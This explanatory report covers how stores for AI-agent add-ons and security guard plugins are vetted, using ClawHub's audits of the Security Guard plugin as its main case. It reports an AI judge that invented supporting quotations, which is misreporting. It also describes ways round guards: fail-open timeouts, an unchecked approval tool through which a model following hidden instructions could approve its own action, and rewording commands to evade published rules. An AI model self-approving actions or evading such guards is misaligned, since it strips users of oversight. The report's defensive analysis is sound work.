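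Anthropic has begun to scan add-ons for malware, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan. It opened its marketplace to companies on its Team plan in February 2026 and introduced the Enterprise scans in August, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). The Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company with ten employees would have to pay for ten seats it doesn't need. Anthropic tells customers without the scans to read the code, but they are also the least likely to employ someone who can.

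DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is also planning a store. DeepSeek could require complete declarations and review from launch, which is easier than imposing them on thousands of publishers who joined under looser rules.

### Which rules have evidence behind them

| Rule | Evidence that it works | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare new add-ons with removed ones and suspend repeat offenders | Good: much of Chrome's rule-breaking came from copies and known publishers | Low, if honest developers can appeal |
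| Scan before listing | Mixed: Google caught most malware early, but what it missed often stayed for months | Low for most add-ons, higher for guards because of false alarms |
| Enforce limits on access | Reasonable: a blocked action can't do harm, but nobody has published before-and-after figures | Some useful guards become impossible |
| Have people review every version | Untested: no published comparison with other extensions | High: few places and slow updates |
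| Require a laboratory certificate | Indirect: tests expose products that detect nothing | High for volunteers and new companies |
| Release updates gradually | Indirect: fewer people receive a faulty release | Low, though protection arrives later |
| Check publishers' identity | Weak: Google left known offenders in its store | Anonymous volunteers can't take part |

An agent store could start by blocking copies of skills it has removed, suspending their publishers and sharing its list with other stores. This rule is the easiest to apply and has the best evidence behind it. It would have dealt with much of the ClawHavoc campaign once someone had identified the first few skills, because 335 of the campaign's skills used nearly identical methods. It wouldn't stop a patient publisher with no known offences, like the one behind Clean Master.

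The most promising addition for guards seems to be a developer's declaration of how the guard works, enforced by the harness. If the developer says a guard runs entirely on the user's machine, it should have no network access, and the harness can ensure that whether or not the developer is honest. For guards that need the network, someone would still have to review what they send.

Stores could settle most of the remaining questions by publishing four kinds of data:

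- **Submissions:** how many add-ons they receive and how many they reject at each stage. This would show whether Google still catches most malware before anyone installs it.
- **Removals:** the reason, the dates on which the harmful version appeared and disappeared, and the number of users who had it. Chaudhry and colleagues found no published reason for 72% of the extensions that had left Chrome's store, and Edge and Firefox publish no reasons at all.
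- **Random audits:** the results of a thorough examination of add-ons chosen by chance, with and without a badge. If 1% of badged add-ons and 3% of the others were harmful, a store would need to examine about 760 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
- **Decisions about security products:** every guard that the platform rejected or removed, with the reason, and whether the platform's own protection had to meet the same standard.

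OpenClaw's dataset is a useful start, but it records the findings of scanners and an AI agent, not which skills harmed anyone. The audits would be the most expensive of the four, but they would be the only way to estimate how many harmful add-ons a store has missed, because removal records include only those that someone found.

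## How much can a careful buyer check?

ClawHub publishes its audits, so anyone can read the findings before deciding whether to install an add-on. Those findings can seem to contradict each other, as they did for Security Guard, a checking plugin for OpenClaw. In May 2026, ClawHub's *Security Guard* audit reported that all 62 antivirus engines run through VirusTotal had rated the plugin clean. On the same page, another scanner, SkillSpector, listed six concerns, all of medium severity.

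### Six concerns about one guard

Security Guard intercepts each tool call and sends it to a server, which classifies the call as safe, too dangerous to run, or in need of the user's approval. The buyer has to supply the server's address.

Two of the six concerns were about data. The plugin sent the server the full arguments of each call, along with identifiers for the user and session. SkillSpector found no sign that the plugin removed passwords or other secrets first.

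One concern was that the README, the manual that comes with the plugin, said tool calls went to an outside service but didn't clearly explain which data left the machine or was kept in logs.

The other three were about actions that could go ahead without approval. If the plugin couldn't deliver its approval request, it recorded an error but didn't refuse the call, so the action might go ahead. If it couldn't detect the OpenClaw version, it assumed a recent one that could fail closed, though an older version might not. A setting also allowed an unanswered request to count as approval. This last one is less serious than it sounds, because the README on ClawHub's *Security Guard* page gives "deny" as the default, and OpenClaw has since stopped plugins from allowing it.

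ClawHub added in its own summary that the chat commands for changing or disabling the guard didn't check who was using them. It advised people to install the plugin only if they controlled and trusted the server.

### Why both verdicts can be right

VirusTotal looks for malware, and SkillSpector looks for broader risks. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write in *ClawHub Security Signals* that VirusTotal tends to miss excessive authority and poorly disclosed behaviour, while SkillSpector tends to miss known malware and anything that shows only when the add-on runs.

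A plugin that sends tool calls to a server its owner chose isn't malware, so an honest guard with careless error handling should get clean results from all 62 engines. These results are less reassuring than they look, because none of the engines tested whether an approval fails safely.

Scanners often disagree. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found that 81.9% of the skills with any warning were flagged by only one scanner. A warning is also weak evidence of intent. SkillSpector warned of data leaving the machine for 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub judged clean in its final verdict and 3.9% of those it judged suspicious. These figures cover skills, not plugins like Security Guard.

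Other guards have had similarly split results. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guardian* audit lists 66 clean results out of 66 alongside three critical findings from another scanner, including code that read environment values and sent data over the network. VirusTotal also found nothing wrong with a guard called claw-sentinel, but ClawHub's *claw-sentinel* audit includes a warning that the guard's setup routine changes OpenClaw's authorisation files and clears pending approvals.

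### The newer version

By November 2026, ClawHub's *Security Guard* audit covered a newer version of the plugin. The audit contains no SkillSpector findings because ClawHub doesn't run that scanner on plugins without bundled skills. The six concerns therefore disappeared from the page whether or not the developers had fixed them.

The newer audit has different warnings. The plugin may write the access key for its server into log files, and it relies on an outdated component, undici, with two known flaws. The more serious flaw can make a program skip the check that it has reached the right server. That could matter for a guard that sends tool calls over the network, though the audit doesn't show that anyone could exploit the flaw in this plugin.

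The newer README, on ClawHub's *OpenClaw security guard plugin* page, is in Chinese, so many buyers would need a translation. It is worth the trouble, because it explains three things that matter more than the antivirus results:

- **Default settings:** the plugin starts with no server address, no rules of its own and a "permissive" mode. In that state, it allows every tool call. Someone who installs it and changes nothing has no protection.
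- **Failures:** if the server doesn't answer within 200 milliseconds, the action goes ahead. After five failures in a row, the plugin stops asking the server for a minute and lets calls through.
- **Approvals:** the plugin blocks a doubtful call and gives the model an approval number. The model is supposed to ask the user and then use a special tool to report that the user agreed. The guard doesn't check calls to that tool, and the README describes no other way of confirming the user's answer. A model that was following hidden instructions might therefore be able to approve its own action.

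### Seven checks before installing

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* tells users to check an add-on's audit status, findings, permissions, owner, source and version before installing it, and warns that a pass "does not replace your own judgment". Users have to check for themselves because OpenClaw prints an audit summary but continues the installation even if the result is "Review".

The sequence below adds questions about data and failure. It starts with the harness because the answer may make the guard unnecessary.

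| Check | Answer for Security Guard | What the answer can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harness already do this? | Partly: OpenClaw has its own sandbox and approvals | Whether they would stop a particular attack |
| Who publishes and owns it? | The README names no company and has a blank where the code's address should be | The owner's intentions, or a future sale |
| What can it reach? | Every tool call, and whatever OpenClaw itself can reach | What it does with that access |
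| Where does the data go? | To a server the buyer chooses, and to local logs | What the server's operator keeps |
| What happens when it fails? | The action goes ahead | Failures that the developers didn't foresee |
| How do updates arrive? | New releases, unless the buyer installs a specific version | Whether the next release is safe |
| Who has tested it? | ClawHub audited it, and the developers have their own software tests | What share of real attacks it stops |

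A familiar name in an add-on's description is weak evidence of who made it. VirusTotal (2026) described two plugins that use its service to protect agents. Both came from the GitHub account of a staff member's personal AI agent, and neither was an official VirusTotal product.

OpenClaw plugins all have nearly the same access, so comparing their access won't help a buyer much in choosing between them. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), plugins run inside OpenClaw's own process, and OpenClaw treats them as trusted code. Cisco's *Plugin scanner* points out that a malicious plugin could read files and intercept web requests.

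Buyers should ask what a guard does on its default settings, as well as what it does when it breaks. ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security* page, for example, describes a guard that starts in "observe" mode, where it records threats but doesn't block them until the user changes the setting.

Users can easily pin a reviewed version of a ClawHub add-on by including its version number in the install command, and OpenClaw will keep to that version. OpenClaw itself also needs to be up to date, because versions up to 2026.4.1 could install plugins from ClawHub without verifying that the files were intact, according to OSV's *OpenClaw B-M3*.

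Someone without a suitable server could reject Security Guard after these checks, because without one the plugin offers only a list of tools to allow, block or ask about. A company that runs its own checking server might find the plugin useful, but would still have to deal with how it handles failures and approvals.

### A trial with invented data

A buyer who still likes a guard can try it where a mistake would do no harm. The trial needs a spare computer or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, along with a new email account and a made-up client list. No real passwords should be used, and any key for a paid AI model should have a low spending limit.

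1. With the guard off, ask the agent to email the fake client list to a second address that you own. Check that it arrives.
2. Turn the guard on, set it to stop such emails, and ask again. Check the guard's log as well as the inbox.
3. Ask for something harmless, such as an email with a meeting time, and see whether the guard interferes.
4. Disconnect the guard's server, remove any local rule that would block the email by itself, and repeat the second step.
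5. Delete the virtual machine and cancel the keys.

The first step rules out the possibility that the model itself refused. *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, warns that a simple pass or fail can hide such a refusal. The model is less likely to refuse if the buyer asks for the email openly than if the request is hidden in a web page. Asking openly also means the buyer doesn't have to rely on a demonstration the vendor has scripted.

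In the third step, a buyer would find that Security Guard's local rules apply to a whole tool, so a rule that stops the agent from sending out the client list also stops it from sending the email about the meeting. The fourth step should confirm that the guard is fail-open.

The README gives the format of the checking server's messages, so a developer can learn more by writing a small stand-in for the server. The stand-in would record everything the plugin sends and tell it to block calls that contain a chosen word. To find out whether the plugin also contacts other addresses, the developer would have to monitor all of the virtual machine's network traffic.

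A failed trial is more informative than a successful one. If a guard can't stop a simple email that the user has set it to block, the buyer has little reason to trust it with anything harder. But a guard that passes ten such tests could still miss about one in four attacks of the same kind, by the same calculation as for a laboratory test. Real attackers also use methods that the buyer hasn't thought of. A guard designed to steal data could pass every step and wait a month before it starts.

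### Does open code solve the problem?

Open source code, often cited by those who would leave the judgment to buyers, protects buyers only if someone competent reads it and the installed program contains the same code.

There is little sign of public review. *After the Party* (2026) examined the OpenClaw skill registry between March and July 2026. Almost every skill had a basic description, but few had feedback from users. Tens of thousands contained signs that they could run commands and use the network. Some people may have read the code without commenting, so the lack of feedback is only indirect evidence that few people review it.

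Attackers can read the code too. HOL Guard publishes its detection rules, and Pogorelec notes that someone who studies them could probably reword a command to get past the simpler ones. HOL's president, Michael Kantor, replied that hiding the rules wouldn't provide real security, and that the guard also checks a command's structure and what it would access. He is probably right about secrecy, since attackers could install a free guard and test commands against it even if its code were closed.

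Checking that the installed program matches the published code is harder than most buyers would expect. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 software packages from their public code and compare the results with what users download. They accepted small differences that don't affect how the program runs, such as timestamps.

The table shows their results for npm, which supplies many OpenClaw plugins. The last column is the product of the other two. Some npm packages have a provenance record, which GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes as a signed statement of which version of the source code a package came from and how it was built.

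| npm packages | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | All packages confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a provenance record | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| With a provenance record | 72.4% | 73.2% | 53% |

The true figure for all of npm is probably lower, because the sample excluded packages with no link to public code. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had a provenance record, depending on the store. The record itself contributed little to these packages' better result, which came mostly from the more orderly habits of the projects that use one.

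A mismatch is rarely evidence of tampering. The mismatches that Solarin and colleagues investigated usually came from different versions of the build tools or from files that an automated process had added or changed. But each mismatch they examined by hand took 30 to 60 minutes to explain, and few buyers would spend that long or know how to do it.

A developer can avoid the matching problem by reading the installed files instead of the public code. With Security Guard, this may be the only practical option, because its README doesn't say where to find the code. The developer would also have to consider components written by others, such as undici, and repeat the work after each update.

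### Asking an AI model to audit the code

Most buyers can't read code, but they can ask an AI model to do it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. The team, which is separate from SkillSonar's, gave Claude Code a public checklist called skill-vetter and had it review 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, using three models. They later repeated the test on SkillSafetyBench, which they hadn't used before.

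| Model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills rejected | Malicious skills caught, SkillSafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 66% |

Suppose 1 guard in 100 is malicious. Approval by Qwen3.6 lowers the chance that a guard is malicious to about 1 in 1,300 at the first set of rates, but only to about 1 in 140 at the SkillSafetyBench rates. The buyer can't know which set applies. Even at the better rates, about seven in eight of the guards the model rejects would be honest.

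Honest guards may be wrongly rejected more often than other honest add-ons. The most common reason for wrongly rejecting a harmless skill was its use of passwords, keys or local settings, which guards often need too. This reason accounted for 42% of the findings that Yang and colleagues examined for skill-vetter. The test didn't cover guards separately, so their rejection rate is unknown.

In 151 of the 177 cases where an audit failed to stop a malicious skill, the model described the harmful part but dismissed it. It often did so because the skill contained only instructions and no program, even though an agent would follow those instructions. A buyer should therefore read the findings as well as the verdict. Yang and colleagues rewrote the checklist to correct such mistakes, which raised GPT-5.4's detection rate on SkillSafetyBench to 79% but lowered Qwen3.6's to 26%.

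Running the audit again is also worthwhile. Over three runs with Qwen3.6, the verdict changed for 2.5% to 33% of skills, depending on the dataset. Each audit took one to two and a half minutes and cost at most about 50 cents. Using another model may also help, because some are more cautious than others. When *SkillProbe* had eight models audit the same 20 popular skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only conditional approval to 45% of them, far more than any other model.

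The buyer should also check the model's evidence by searching the guard's files for each line the model quotes, which takes seconds and needs no knowledge of programming. In early runs of an experiment described in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), one AI judge invented supporting quotations for most of the successful attacks it claimed to have found. Because the files might contain instructions aimed at the auditing agent, it should have no internet access and no permission to run code, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

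### What different buyers can do

The times below are rough estimates for one guard.

| Buyer | Realistic checks | Time | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical user | The harness's own settings, the audit page, the publisher, the default settings and the README, with an AI model to explain them | About an hour | What the code does and where data really goes |
| Developer | All of the above, plus reading the installed files, two or three AI audits and the trial with a stand-in server | One or two days | Performance against new attacks |
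| Company security team | All of the above, plus rebuilding the package, longer network monitoring, a contract with the vendor and a trial with a few staff | Two to four weeks | The vendor's future conduct and rare failures |

A non-technical user can more easily find a reason to reject a guard than a good reason to trust one. In an hour, they can learn that Security Guard allows everything until someone configures it, but not whether a better-designed guard copies data. They can still limit the damage by not giving the agent access to their most valuable accounts.

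A company can also enforce its decision. OpenClaw lets an administrator set an installation policy that allows, warns about or blocks a plugin, and employees can't override a block with the command that skips other prompts. The team could approve one version of a guard and block the rest. If the vendor releases a version every week and each review takes three hours, reviewing every version of a single guard would take about 156 hours a year, or roughly four working weeks.
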